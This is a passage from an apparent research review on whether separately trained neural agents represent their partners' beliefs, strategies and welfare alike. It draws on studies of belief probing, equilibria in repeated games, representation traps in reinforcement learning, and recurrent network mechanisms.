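*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying this approach to social partners. Its agents are simple random automata, each with a hidden memory. Each agent's action becomes the other's input, and a transformer reads the stream of both agents' actions and predicts what comes next.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that an observer can keep separate beliefs about each agent's memory, rather than beliefs about every combination of the two, provided that it sees all the actions and that the memories start out unrelated. This works because, given the actions, learning about one agent's memory reveals nothing more about the other's. In their main experiment, separate beliefs take 5 numbers instead of 11, counting one agent's latest action as part of its state. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in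 *Transformers learn factored representations*, had already found a similar reduction for processes that did not interact in both directions. A transformer trained on five independent processes used about 10 dimensions, although a joint representation of all five could vary in 242.

The transformers in the feedback experiment represented the beliefs about each agent in a separate subspace. Linear probes recovered both sets of beliefs on new sequences with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. In a version with the agents' roles swapped, probes on untrained transformers already reached at least 0.83. Training still cut the probes' error by a factor of 40 to 280.

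To test whether the network uses these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced its belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence and left the rest alone. They compared the resulting prediction with the one a Bayesian observer would make from the altered pair of beliefs. The edit closed about 98 percent of the gap between the network's original prediction and the Bayesian one. Partial edits produced the intermediate predictions that Bayes' rule requires. The edits worked only after the researchers fitted a map from beliefs to activations. Inverting the probes was less effective, apparently because probes sometimes pick up faint copies of a belief that have little influence on the output.

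The method failed on pairs that included one kind of automaton. In three of the four cases, the edits closed 69 to 90 percent of the gap, and in the fourth they moved the prediction further from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation for this. Overlap between the two subspaces doesn't account for it, because the subspaces also overlapped in pairs where the edits worked.

Beliefs also stay separate only when the agent can see everything. When the researchers hid one agent's actions, the two sets of beliefs became entangled, and in one example an ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The trained networks also used more dimensions, averaging about 27 instead of 16. Beliefs could become entangled in the same way if an agent sees only the total of a group's contributions. A search for a separate code for each partner might then fail even if the agent predicts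 perfectly.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained five networks for each main set-up. The runs share the architecture and the automata but differ in starting weights and in the sequences sampled for training. The researchers compared each run with the Bayesian optimum and did not compare runs with each other. The experiment therefore shows that the same beliefs can be read from repeated runs, but not whether one run's probe or geometry carries over to another. The networks also only predict interactions, so they choose no actions and earn no reward. The automata have no payoffs either, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to a partner's welfare.

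### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks when two models of the same behaviour must share structure. A transducer is a system with hidden states that responds to inputs with random outputs, such as a partner responding to an agent's moves. The answer depends on what kind of model an agent builds:

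- **Ordinary hidden-state models** need not agree. Cifuentes gives a simple behaviour whose different models have no common simplification, even an approximate one.
- **Linear models** keep a vector, apply a linear map to it after each observation, and read probabilities from it linearly. The smallest linear models of a given behaviour are identical up to an invertible linear map. If a second behaviour is close enough to the first, its smallest model maps onto the first's, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.
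- **Predictive models** have states that contain nothing about the future beyond what the observed history reveals. Their smallest versions also agree approximately, but only if the two behaviours remain close after every possible history, however rare.

The last condition is hard to meet. Two groups of partners might behave alike except after a betrayal that almost never happens. Agents trained on the two groups would see nearly the same data, but their smallest predictive models could still be very different.

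The partner example shows what the linear theorem assumes. The probability of a particular sequence of replies is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^C\, 0.1^D) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^C\, 0.9^D).$$

A linear model stores the two terms and multiplies each by 0.9 or 0.1 after every reply. The agent that stores the probability does the same but also rescales the terms to add up to 1. The log-odds agent is not a linear model, because no linear function of the log-odds gives the chance of a cooperative reply. The agents covered by the theorem therefore agree partly because it excludes agents whose predictions are not linear in what they store.

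Even for linear models, agreement up to an invertible map lets probes transfer but doesn't guarantee a high CKA. The result also covers only the smallest models, and trained networks usually contain extra information. Cifuentes concludes that if networks trained on similar data contain models of this kind, a linear map should translate between the networks. Cifuentes proposes an experiment to look for such models but has not run it.

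### Is partner welfare forced?

An agent that predicts optimally must track its partner's welfare only if two histories that differ in welfare, but match in every other relevant way, require different predictions. When each gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, the partner's payoff so far is 3*g* − *k*, where *g* is the number of gifts the agent has given and *k* is the number the partner has given.

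**A selfish agent with a fixed partner** does not need to track its partner's payoff. The reciprocator and the defector, for example, follow rules that ignore their own payoffs. After three cooperative replies and one defection, the partner's payoff is 3 × 4 − 3 = 9. After two cooperative replies, it is 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. The agent's belief about the partner is the same in both cases, so an agent that stored only its belief state could not distinguish the two cases. A real network might still represent the payoff, as the transformers in the random-walk study represented details of position they did not need, but different architectures would have no common reason to do so.

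**A partner whose conduct depends on its payoff** may force an agent to track that payoff. Suppose a partner gives with probability 0.9 while its total payoff is positive and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Partners with totals of 4 and 9 behave alike now, but if the agent stops giving, the partner with 4 will reach zero sooner. To predict all of the partner's future behaviour, the agent must track the total, 3*g* − *k*, or something equivalent to it. The balance of favours, *g* − *k*, is not enough. A selfish agent would also use the total to increase its own payoff, because it earns most by giving only when the partner is about to reach zero.

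But not every payoff-driven partner has this effect. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. In this game its payoff is good exactly when the agent has just given, so the agent can predict the partner's next move from the last two moves, without tracking its total payoff.

**An agent rewarded for its partner's payoff** must track welfare in some form, because its designer made welfare part of the reward. Many reinforcement learning methods train an agent to estimate its future reward, which here means estimating what the partner will receive. The agent still doesn't need a running total of the partner's payoffs. It can use the payoff rule and its belief about the partner's type to calculate that, if it gives, the partner can expect to gain 2.9 − 0.8*p* in that round. It should also give every time, whichever type it faces,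 since a gift adds 3 to the partner's payoff and increases the partner's own expected giving by at most 0.8. The total matters only if the reward depends on it, for example if the agent earns a bonus when the partner finishes with at least 10, since a partner with 4 then needs more help than one with 9.

If agents rewarded for their partner's welfare all encoded that welfare alike, the shared reward would be enough to explain it. Pairing agents with payoff-sensitive partners would better test whether welfare is a natural abstraction, because even selfish agents would then have a reason to represent it.

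## Why might separately trained agents encode partners differently?

What an optimal agent must remember depends on its partners and on what it is trying to do with them. In a repeated game, two training runs can settle on different strategies, which require the agent to remember different things. A reinforcement learning agent's actions also affect the data it learns from, so a small early difference between runs can grow.

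### One game, several memories

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection, but the repeated game has many. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes that having many equilibria makes cooperation possible but leaves open which one a population will reach.

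An agent that always defects doesn't need to remember anything about its partner. Tit-for-tat needs to remember the partner's last move. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever, needs to remember whether the partner has ever defected. In the table, 1 means that the agent's memory leads it to defect.

| Partner's moves | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
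|---|---|---|---|
| CCCCC | no memory | 0 | 0 |
| CCDCC | no memory | 0 | 1 |
| CCCCD | no memory | 1 | 1 |
| DDDDD | no memory | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need just two internal states, but their CKA on these partners is only 0.33. More forgiving strategies can need more states. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, needs three, according to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019). *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019) notes that the number of states also doesn't show how far back a strategy looks. Grim trigger's current state, for example, may record a defection from hundreds of rounds ago.

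Which equilibria exist depends partly on the discount factor *γ*, the weight an agent gives to a reward one round later. In the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, two grim-trigger players each earn 1 per round, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − *γ*). A player who defects earns 2 once and nothing afterwards, so cooperation holds only if *γ* is at least 1/2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that an experiment reporting defection at *γ* = 0.4 and cooperation at *γ* = 0.6 has measured this threshold and shows nothing about the algorithm. Changing the architecture can also change which outcomes are possible.

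Learning rules out some strategies but can leave more than one stable. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies learners that rarely explore and that see both players' last moves. In repeated donation games, always defecting is stable for these learners, and grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can be. Tit-for-tat is never stable, because giving to a tit-for-tat partner lowers a player's payoff by *c* now and raises it by *b* in the next round, regardless of the previous moves. The best reply is therefore to always give or never give, and neither requires any memory.

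### Do learners reach different outcomes?

In LOLA, a 2018 method, each agent accounts for how its own policy will affect the other's next learning step. LOLA agents learn to reciprocate when their policies are small tables of probabilities. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) instead gave the agents recurrent networks that read the whole history. Over ten seeds, LOLA agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to always defect. Agents trained with POLA, the paper's own method, cooperated with each other far more consistently and still defected against an agent that always defected.

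LOLA is unreliable partly because its updates depend on how a network's weights encode its policy. Zhao and colleagues made two networks with the same architecture and policy but different weights. After one LOLA update, the networks had very different policies. POLA penalises changes in the policy itself, and its update left the two networks' policies much closer.

Weis and colleagues later produced cooperation without modelling the partner's learning. Their sequence models cooperated when trained against a mixture of other learners and random fixed strategies. The models ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner, or when they were told whom they were facing and didn't have to infer it from the record. Each result held on average over ten seeds, so here the range of partners and the available information mattered more than the seed. Both studies show that training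 can lead to strategies with different memory needs, but neither compared hidden states, so this is only indirect evidence that the agents encode partners differently.

### How an early preference shapes a representation

Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of images, an agent has a policy that determines what it sees next. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use a small model in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* to show how this can keep an agent choosing the worse of two options.

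The agent chooses between two branches, S and E. The environment then activates two of three features, and the agent must report their values from a memory with two dimensions. Three directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so some features must interfere. Let $g_{ij}$ be the squared cosine of the angle between the directions for features *i* and *j*. When both features are active, the expected squared error is $2g_{ij}$, ignoring noise.

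Branch S activates features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3, with equal probability. Branch E activates features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2. The average errors are therefore

$$D_S = g_{13} + g_{23}, \qquad D_E = g_{12} + g_{13}.$$

If the agent chooses E with probability *p*, the best representation for its data minimises

$$(1-p)D_S + pD_E = p\,g_{12} + g_{13} + (1-p)\,g_{23}.$$

An agent that always chooses S never meets features 1 and 2 together, so it can store them in the same direction without losing reward. Suppose S gives a reward of 0 and E gives 0.5 before errors. With this representation, errors would reduce the reward from E by 1, to −0.5, so the agent keeps choosing S. An agent that always chooses E would instead store features 2 and 3 in the same direction and receive 0.5. Each representation is the best possible one for the data its agent collects.

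If the agent refits its representation perfectly as its policy changes, the starting policy determines the outcome. With this reward gap, runs that start below about *p* = 0.44 end at S, and runs that start above it end at E.

The model does not include a partner, but in a social version, features 1 and 2 could be a partner's generosity and need. An agent would have to weigh these together only when it considers helping. An agent that seldom helps could therefore confuse the two with little effect on its overall performance, but its help would be misdirected whenever it did try.

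The effect also appeared in neural networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, only 4 of the 100 runs that started with a low preference for E ended up favouring it, compared with all 100 runs that started with a high preference. With a 64-dimensional bottleneck, every run favoured E. A trap in the theoretical model also requires more features than dimensions, so an agent with ample memory and few facts to track may never get stuck in one.

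### How often would two runs agree?

Let *q* be the probability that a run starts below the tipping point. Two independent runs both end at S with probability $q^2$ and both end at E with probability $(1-q)^2$. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues give the chance that the two runs share the same overlaps between features as

$$p_{\text{agree}} = q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 1 - 2q(1-q).$$

They call agreement unreliable when this chance is below 0.8. It is at most 0.8 when $q(1-q) \ge 0.1$, which means that *q* lies between

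$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{0.6}}{2} \approx 0.113 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{0.6}}{2} \approx 0.887.$$

Even if 88 percent of runs reach the same outcome, two randomly chosen runs agree less than 80 percent of the time. If the starting value of *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a tipping point of 0.44 means that two runs agree about 51 percent of the time. Agreement is rarer when there are more possible outcomes. If runs were equally likely to learn always defect, win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger, two runs would learn the same strategy a third of the time.

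The proposed remedy is replay, which mixes stored past experience into the training data so that an avoided action keeps some influence on the representation. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps* proves a sufficient condition. Let Δ be the best action's lead over the next best when each has a representation fitted to it alone. Let $\varepsilon_J$ be the extra error that some action must suffer, at a minimum, when all actions share one representation. If the representation is fitted perfectly and the agent's value estimates are exact, replay leads to the best action whenever that action's guaranteed share *w* of the training data satisfies

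$$w > \frac{\varepsilon_J}{\Delta}.$$

The agent must also start with some chance of choosing the best action, and imperfect fitting or value estimates raise the required share.

In the three-feature model, Δ is the gap in base reward and $\varepsilon_J$ is 7/16. Since *w* cannot exceed 1, the gap must be more than 7/16. Even with a gap of 0.5, branch E would have to supply over 87.5 percent of the training data. If the experimenter doesn't know which branch is better and replays both equally, the guaranteed share is at most half, so the gap must exceed 7/8.

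Less replay might still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. On two standard control tasks, rebalanced replay raised one learning method's returns on both, but raised another's only slightly on one task and lowered them on the other. Those comparisons measured returns, so they don't show whether replay makes representations agree. In social games, stored experience also goes out of date if the partner is still learning.

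### Equal scores, different policies

Separately trained agents can earn similar rewards and still behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. The standard methods earned high returns, but their action probabilities differed greatly between runs. On a running task, one agent began with a small hop, another with a walk and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

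The paper's method, QED, makes a policy more random wherever the run's two estimates of an action's value disagree. This keeps all runs close to the same uniform policy until their estimates settle. QED cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold. Moderate settings did not reduce return, while the strictest reduced it by about 5 percent with one base algorithm and over 10 percent with the other.

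Cooperative games also involve conventions, which are arbitrary until a team adopts them. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. Agents trained with copies of themselves score well, but *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that their conventions often fail with independently trained partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a tiny version of this problem, in which the first player must take a different action for each of two cards. Two codes work equally well, so if training picks one at random, separately trained partners will understand each other half the time.

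A convention can also make two agents look more alike than they are. Suppose agents from two teams both store the first player's card as +1 or −1, but the teams use opposite codes to signal it. If an experimenter replays the same signals to both agents, one agent's number is always the negative of the other's. Their CKA is 1, and the linear map between them just changes the sign. If a probe that reads the card from one agent is applied to the other through that map, it will be wrong in every game the other agent plays with its own team.

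People and agents can differ in this way too. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares how often Hanabi plays failed with how often they should fail if hints had only their literal meaning. Plays by people from an online community that teaches conventions failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal prediction, and plays by the agents that relied most on conventions failed 22 points less often. The two groups differed most in the rare cases where a hint pointed to a card other than the one it named. People made good use of such hints, and the agents hardly did. Skill doesn't explain the difference, since those agents had the higher average score.

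Training can discourage arbitrary conventions. Other-Play, for example, prevents agents from relying on choices between symmetric options. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested it in a cooperative game called Yokai, with eleven implementations built on GRUs or LSTMs. Agents scored 4.85 on average with partners from another implementation and 4.89 with partners that differed only in seed. This is some evidence that behaviour can converge across architectures, but it covers one game and one method, and leaves out eleven other implementations whose agents played poorly even with their own training partners. The researchers also did not examine hidden states.

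### Does matching agents by behaviour assume the answer?

If one agent always defects and another reciprocates, a difference between their memories refutes the claim that any two agents trained on the same game will converge, but not the narrower claim that agents solving the same problem will. Suppose ten training runs produce five agents that reciprocate and five that defect, and that representations agree within each group but never across groups. Agreement is then perfect within groups but only 44 percent overall (20 of the 45 possible pairs). Reporting only one of these figures would hide either the agreement within groups or how often training produces different strategies.

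Comparing only agents that behave alike guarantees some similarity in their representations. For example, two recurrent agents that both play tit-for-tat must both encode the partner's last move in some form. Finding this encoding in both would confirm that the experimenter had matched them correctly, but it would not be evidence that training tends to produce it.

However, the geometry is still not fixed, because a linear final layer can undo any invertible linear change to the representation before it. Shi and colleagues tested this with linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size passed their tests of agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 samples upwards. Weight decay had a weaker effect in image networks,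 where neighbours agreed on the larger training set even without it.

Agents that match in the situations tested may also differ in others. The last-move and counting agents described at the start play the same moves until a player makes a mistake, and the two networks Zhao and colleagues built had the same policy until LOLA updated them.

How the experimenter matches the agents therefore matters. Matching on reward alone ensures only that the agents are equally successful, and their behaviour can still vary a lot, as it did in Hussing and colleagues' runs. Matching move by move guarantees in advance more of the agreement being tested. Choosing the matching rule after looking at the hidden states would be worse, because the experimenter could keep whichever runs happened to agree. A method like QED avoids discarding runs, but it adds a shared pressure that may itself cause the agreement.

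When agents behave the same way, the most informative variables to compare are those that their behaviour does not require them to encode. Agents that play tit-for-tat must all encode the partner's last move, but they may differ in whether they encode its total contributions or its welfare.

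## Do separately trained networks agree when the task has no partner?

Researchers have compared thousands of separately trained networks on tasks such as holding a signal in memory, reproducing a time interval and driving a simulated car. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and related work and reports a general trend towards similar representations across seeds, sizes and architectures, but adds that nobody fully knows how far the trend extends. None of the tasks in this section involves a partner, so they bear on social memory only by analogy. Some of the analogies are close, though. For example, a network that must remember the last signal on each of three channels has the same memory task as an agent that plays tit-for-tat with three partners.

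### One memory task, 2,880 networks

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, includes three tasks, one of which is the three-channel flip-flop task. Each channel occasionally carries a signal of +1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the latest signal on every channel. The researchers combined four recurrent architectures, three network sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and two activation functions, which turn a unit's input into its output. Tanh squeezes the output between −1 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They trained each of the 96 designs with 30 seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task, and all of them reached low error.

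The geometry of the hidden states, measured with SVCCA, differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions. CKA gave similar results. The researchers then looked at each network's fixed points. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the network stays in while its input $x^*$ is constant:

$$h^* = F(h^*, x^*),$$

where *F* is the network's update rule. In a typical flip-flop network, there are eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered signals, roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lie between them and steer the hidden state from one corner to another when a new signal arrives. To compare these layouts without regard to their shape, the researchers started each network near each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went. The resulting tables of transition probabilities were very similar across architectures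 and activation functions.

This comparison requires every network to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the less than 10 percent of networks that differed from the most common number. The discarded networks are also the most likely to have solved the task differently, which makes the agreement somewhat weaker than it looks.

In another task, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and must report the running total of whichever stream a cue selects. This resembles keeping a running score of a partner's cooperation. All the architectures solved it with an approximate line of fixed points, along which the hidden state moves as the total changes. But the plain recurrent networks stored the total along a single direction, while the gated ones (such as GRUs and LSTMs) spread it over many directions. Unlike in the flip-flop task, the layout of the fixed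 points also varied with the activation function.

Geometric scores can be misleading. On the same task, they reflected the choice of activation function more than whether a network could do the task. Plain ReLU networks before and after training scored as more alike, on average, than trained ReLU and trained tanh networks.

### One task, several mechanisms

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found more variety, even among networks of the same design. They trained 400 plain recurrent networks on each of three tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and must then wait the same interval before producing its own pulse. Four types of solution accounted for 93 percent of the networks.

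In some networks, the first pulse starts the hidden state along a path that ends in a response, and the second pulse moves it back to an earlier point on that path. If the second pulse is late enough, these networks respond before the pulse arrives. In other networks, the hidden state circles in a closed loop until the second pulse sends it to a separate region. Both kinds perform well on the intervals used in training and behave differently only on longer ones, much as the last-move and counting agents differ only after a mistake.

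Architecture affected which solutions appeared. Some types appeared in plain networks, GRUs and LSTMs, but the most common type among the GRUs appeared in none of the 400 plain networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks that switch between rhythms also had different internal structures depending on their starting weights, although some features recurred across most runs.

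Turner and colleagues suggest that the 2019 networks agreed much better because their tasks demand an informative output at every step, whereas Turner's tasks demand one only at the end of a trial. They did not test this explanation, but when they retested the running-total task, they found that networks differed in degree, without the sharp differences in kind seen elsewhere. If they are right about the cause, an agent that must respond to its partner's every move has less freedom in how it represents that partner than an agent that watches for 20 rounds and then decides once whether to trust it.

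### What makes mechanisms more alike?

In the largest follow-up, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 starting points for each basic set-up. To compare mechanisms, they fitted a linear rule that predicts how each network's activity changes from one step to the next, then measured how much two networks' rules differed after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

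The rules became more alike when the researchers made the task harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay over which a network had to remember a signal, or asking for a second output. The networks' weights became less alike. The greater similarity of the rules supports Cao and Yamins's idea that a harder task leaves fewer workable solutions. An agent that remembers many partners over long gaps might then have less choice of mechanism than one that always faces the same partner. For a partner who returns after a long absence, this is in tension with Turner and colleagues' conjecture, because the agent has much to remember but no need to act on it in the meantime.

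Geometry, again measured with SVCCA, did not follow the same pattern as the mechanisms. The main experiments used only plain tanh networks, so they show how much seeds matter but don't test the effect of architecture.

Even a mechanism that nearly every network shares may come from the way people train networks. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied about the simplest memory task there is, which is to receive a number *z* and report it after a delay *τ*. Their basic network is linear:

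$$\dot{x} = -x + Wx + b\,u(t), \qquad y = c \cdot x,$$

where *u* is the input and *y* the output. The task requires only that $y(\tau) = z$, and a great many choices of *W* and *b* achieve this.

If the network must also keep its weights small, the best solution holds the number along one direction until the network needs it. If it must keep its total activity small, the best solutions resemble a chain. The network passes the number through a series of directions, amplifying it on the way, and it reaches the output at the right moment. The chain is quiet for most of the delay but sensitive to noise. Qian and Pehlevan prove that

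$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2,$$

where $E_x$ is the total activity and $E_q$ measures how strongly noise disturbs the output, so reducing one eventually raises the other.

They found the same trade-off in tanh networks that had to remember one of two signals. With a strong penalty on weights, the networks stored the signals as two stable fixed points. When the weight penalty was weak enough relative to the penalty on activity, those fixed points disappeared. Ordinary training already favours small weights, and every network in the 2019 study also had an explicit weight penalty. The fixed points those networks shared may therefore reflect this pressure toward small weights as much as the task.

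### Recurrent agents that choose their actions

The networks described so far all learned from correct answers. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead examined reinforcement learning agents with memory, including GRUs and Mamba models, in mazes and simple video games. An agent played the same maze many times and kept its hidden state between attempts. Once it had found a good route, its hidden state settled into a closed loop. Small disturbances to the loop died away in trained agents and grew in untrained ones.

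The canonical correlations between the geometry of these loops and the geometry of the routes exceeded 0.7 in all ten dimensions examined. In a random network forced to produce the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the first three dimensions. Keeping only the best-matched dimensions of a good hidden state and randomising the rest cut the time an agent typically needed to settle on its route from about 250 steps to about 50.

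Li and colleagues compare hidden states with behaviour within each agent, but never compare one agent's hidden states with another's. They suggest that agents trained on the same task should end up with similar geometry, because each agent's hidden states mirror the same behaviour. That doesn't follow from the correlations. If one dimension in each of two agents correlates at 0.7 with the same feature of behaviour, the two dimensions could correlate with each other at anywhere from about 0 to 1.

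### Joining one agent's encoder to another's controller

Stitching experiments compare agents directly. A game-playing agent has an encoder, which turns the screen into a list of numbers, and a controller, which turns those numbers into an action. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) joined encoders and controllers from separately trained agents in a car-racing game. Their method trains agents from the start on relative representations, with frames from the game as anchors.

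A later method, SAPS, works on ordinary agents that have already finished training. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses matched frames to fit a linear map plus an offset from one encoder's output to the other's. The matched frames come from recolouring images or replaying the same actions in two versions of the game. The table gives average scores with standard deviations. The last column shows intact ordinary agents trained for the encoder's view and the controller's task.

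| Encoder and controller | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS | Intact agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, both trained on green grass, different seeds | 175 ± 304 | 781 ± 108 | 822 ± 62 | 829 ± 54 |
| Racing, distant-camera encoder, green-grass controller | 152 ± 204 | 527 ± 142 | 714 ± 45 | 872 ± 35 |
| Racing, green-grass encoder, slow-driving controller | 148 ± 328 | 268 ± 14 | 764 ± 287 | 996 |
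| Moon landing, same conditions, different seeds | −413 ± 72 | none | 19 ± 56 | 221 ± 86 |

The two agents in the top row differ only in their seed. They could not use each other's encoders directly, but a linear map restored almost the whole score. The researchers fitted the map to matched frames and not to reward, so it could not have learned the task, which is the usual worry with a trained stitch. SAPS is better evidence than R3L on whether agents agree without being made to, because R3L gives all its agents a common format during training.

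Both methods failed in some settings. R3L did badly with the slow-driving controller, partly because its slow-driving agents were weak even when intact, scoring 624 against 996 for ordinary agents. In the moon-landing game, the researchers could not train R3L agents at all. SAPS beat direct joining in that game but fell far short of an intact agent. When they paired an encoder with a controller trained under weaker gravity, SAPS scored −242, barely better than direct joining at −276.

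The moon-landing result is especially informative because the representations looked well matched. In both games, alignment raised the average cosine similarity of matched frames from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small remaining errors are enough to send the lander off course. A social agent that defects forever after one betrayal could be just as sensitive, because a single misread move could ruin the rest of the game even when the map is accurate on average.

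These encoders have no memory, so they can represent only what is visible in the last few frames. The experiments therefore show that separately trained agents' representations of what they currently see can match up to a linear map. They don't test whether the same is true of remembered information, such as a partner's record, which does not appear on the screen.

### The learning objective changes the geometry

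Two agents with the same architecture and the same image inputs can solve the same maze and still differ in which positions they represent as similar. Halvagal and colleagues showed this by training one agent with DQN, which estimates the future reward from each action, and another with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The DQN agent's hidden states were similar for positions that were equivalent by the maze's symmetry, while the PPO agent's were similar for positions that called for the same action.

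DQN also learns from stored experience, while PPO learns from data collected under its current policy. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained a third agent on a smaller maze with SARSA, which estimates rewards as DQN does but learns from its current policy as PPO does. This agent grouped positions as the DQN agent did, so the objective was the more likely cause. DQN and PPO differed in the same way in a pole-balancing task and in the video game Pong, though the signal for symmetry was weaker in Pong.

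The way the input describes the task can also affect the representations. When the researchers described a simplified version of the maze to a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, positions with the same best move had similar representations regardless of the wording. But the representations reflected the symmetry between positions only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree.

Social agents could differ in a comparable way. In the earlier game, a gift costs 1 and brings the receiver 3, and the partner is either a reciprocator or a near-constant defector. An agent that maximizes only its current-round payoff should cooperate both with a partner it knows nothing about and with one that has cooperated twice and never defected, though the expected payoffs are 0.5 and 1.67. Training on payoffs would therefore encourage the agent to distinguish these partners, while training on actions alone would encourage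 it to treat them alike. The experiments don't establish that this would happen, because their agents had no recurrent memory and could see everything relevant at each step.

### Which kind of agreement would carry over to a partner?

These studies test whether a linear map connects two networks, whether their geometry matches, and whether they use the same mechanism. The answers can differ for the same two networks. Suppose two agents see a partner's move, +1 or −1, and must remember it for ten steps before replying. One agent holds the move in a single unit. The other has a chain of ten units and passes the move to the next unit at each step.

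The two agents' hidden states have a CKA of 1 at any single step, but 0.32 when pooled across all ten steps. A linear map recovers the single unit's activity perfectly from the chain by summing the chain's ten units. The best linear map in the other direction explains only 10 percent of the variance, because the single unit carries no information about how much time has passed. The mechanisms also differ. If the reply is due after twelve steps instead of ten, the single unit still holds the move, but the chain has lost it.

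Agreement up to a linear map seems the kind most likely to carry over to social memory, at least for facts that agents need in order to act. SAPS found it between seeds, and the work on belief states found that networks of several architectures encode the same beliefs in linearly readable form. Neither result gives much reason to expect such agreement for facts that agents can ignore, which for many would include a partner's welfare.

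There is less reason to expect the geometry to match. It changed with the activation function in the 2019 networks and with the learning objective in the maze. Harder tasks made the mechanisms more alike across networks, but not the geometry.

Whether separately trained networks use the same mechanism probably depends on what the agent has to remember. Networks trained in the usual way might well store a partner's last move as a pair of stable fixed points, and a running score as an approximate line of such points. When the agent needs a memory only once, at a known time, alternatives such as the chain are more plausible.

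But two agents could share a mechanism and still remember different facts. Networks could store the memory that either tit-for-tat or grim trigger needs as two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The 2019 method sets the incoming signals to zero when it looks for fixed points, so it could find the same layout in both agents. The agents would differ when the partner cooperates after a defection, which returns the tit-for-tat agent to its original state but leaves the grim-trigger agent in the state it entered after the defection. An experimenter would have to replay such histories to both agents, and probe what they store, before concluding that they share a representation of the partner.

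## What has been found inside agents trained to deal with others?

Researchers have found signals for a partner's speed, presence and position inside agents that work with, follow or chase that partner. They mostly wanted to know whether an agent forms such signals at all, so their results are only partial evidence on whether independently trained agents form the same ones.

### Partners' speed in a shared kitchen

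The two jobs in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen experiments were putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner had a waiting time for each job, which was the number of steps between its actions. The waiting times were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. The agent had a fixed waiting time of 2 and could tell its partner which job to do. It was rewarded for making soup and got no extra reward for predicting its partner's actions.

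A partner's speed is related to its contribution history but distinct from it. A partner that waits one step between actions can do far more of the work than one that waits nine, and the agent has to estimate the partner's speed from what the partner has done so far.

The researchers trained agents under three conditions, separately in each of five kitchen layouts.

| Training condition | Partners met in training | Agent directs the partner | How well probes recovered speed |
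|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Many | Yes | Best |
| Single-partner | One | Yes | Less well |
| Non-influential | Many | No | Worst |

For each condition and layout, they recorded 20 games with each of 46 partners. They then fitted linear probes to predict the partner's speed at one of the jobs from the hidden states, averaged over the game up to a given step. The 20 games had different seeds, but these set only the starting state of each game, so the games don't represent 20 separate training runs.

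The researchers fitted the probes on 16 of the 20 games with each partner and tested them on the other four. The results therefore hold for new games, but the fitting data already included every combination of speeds in the test. The baseline was a probe fitted to random numbers, which is less strict than a probe on an untrained network.

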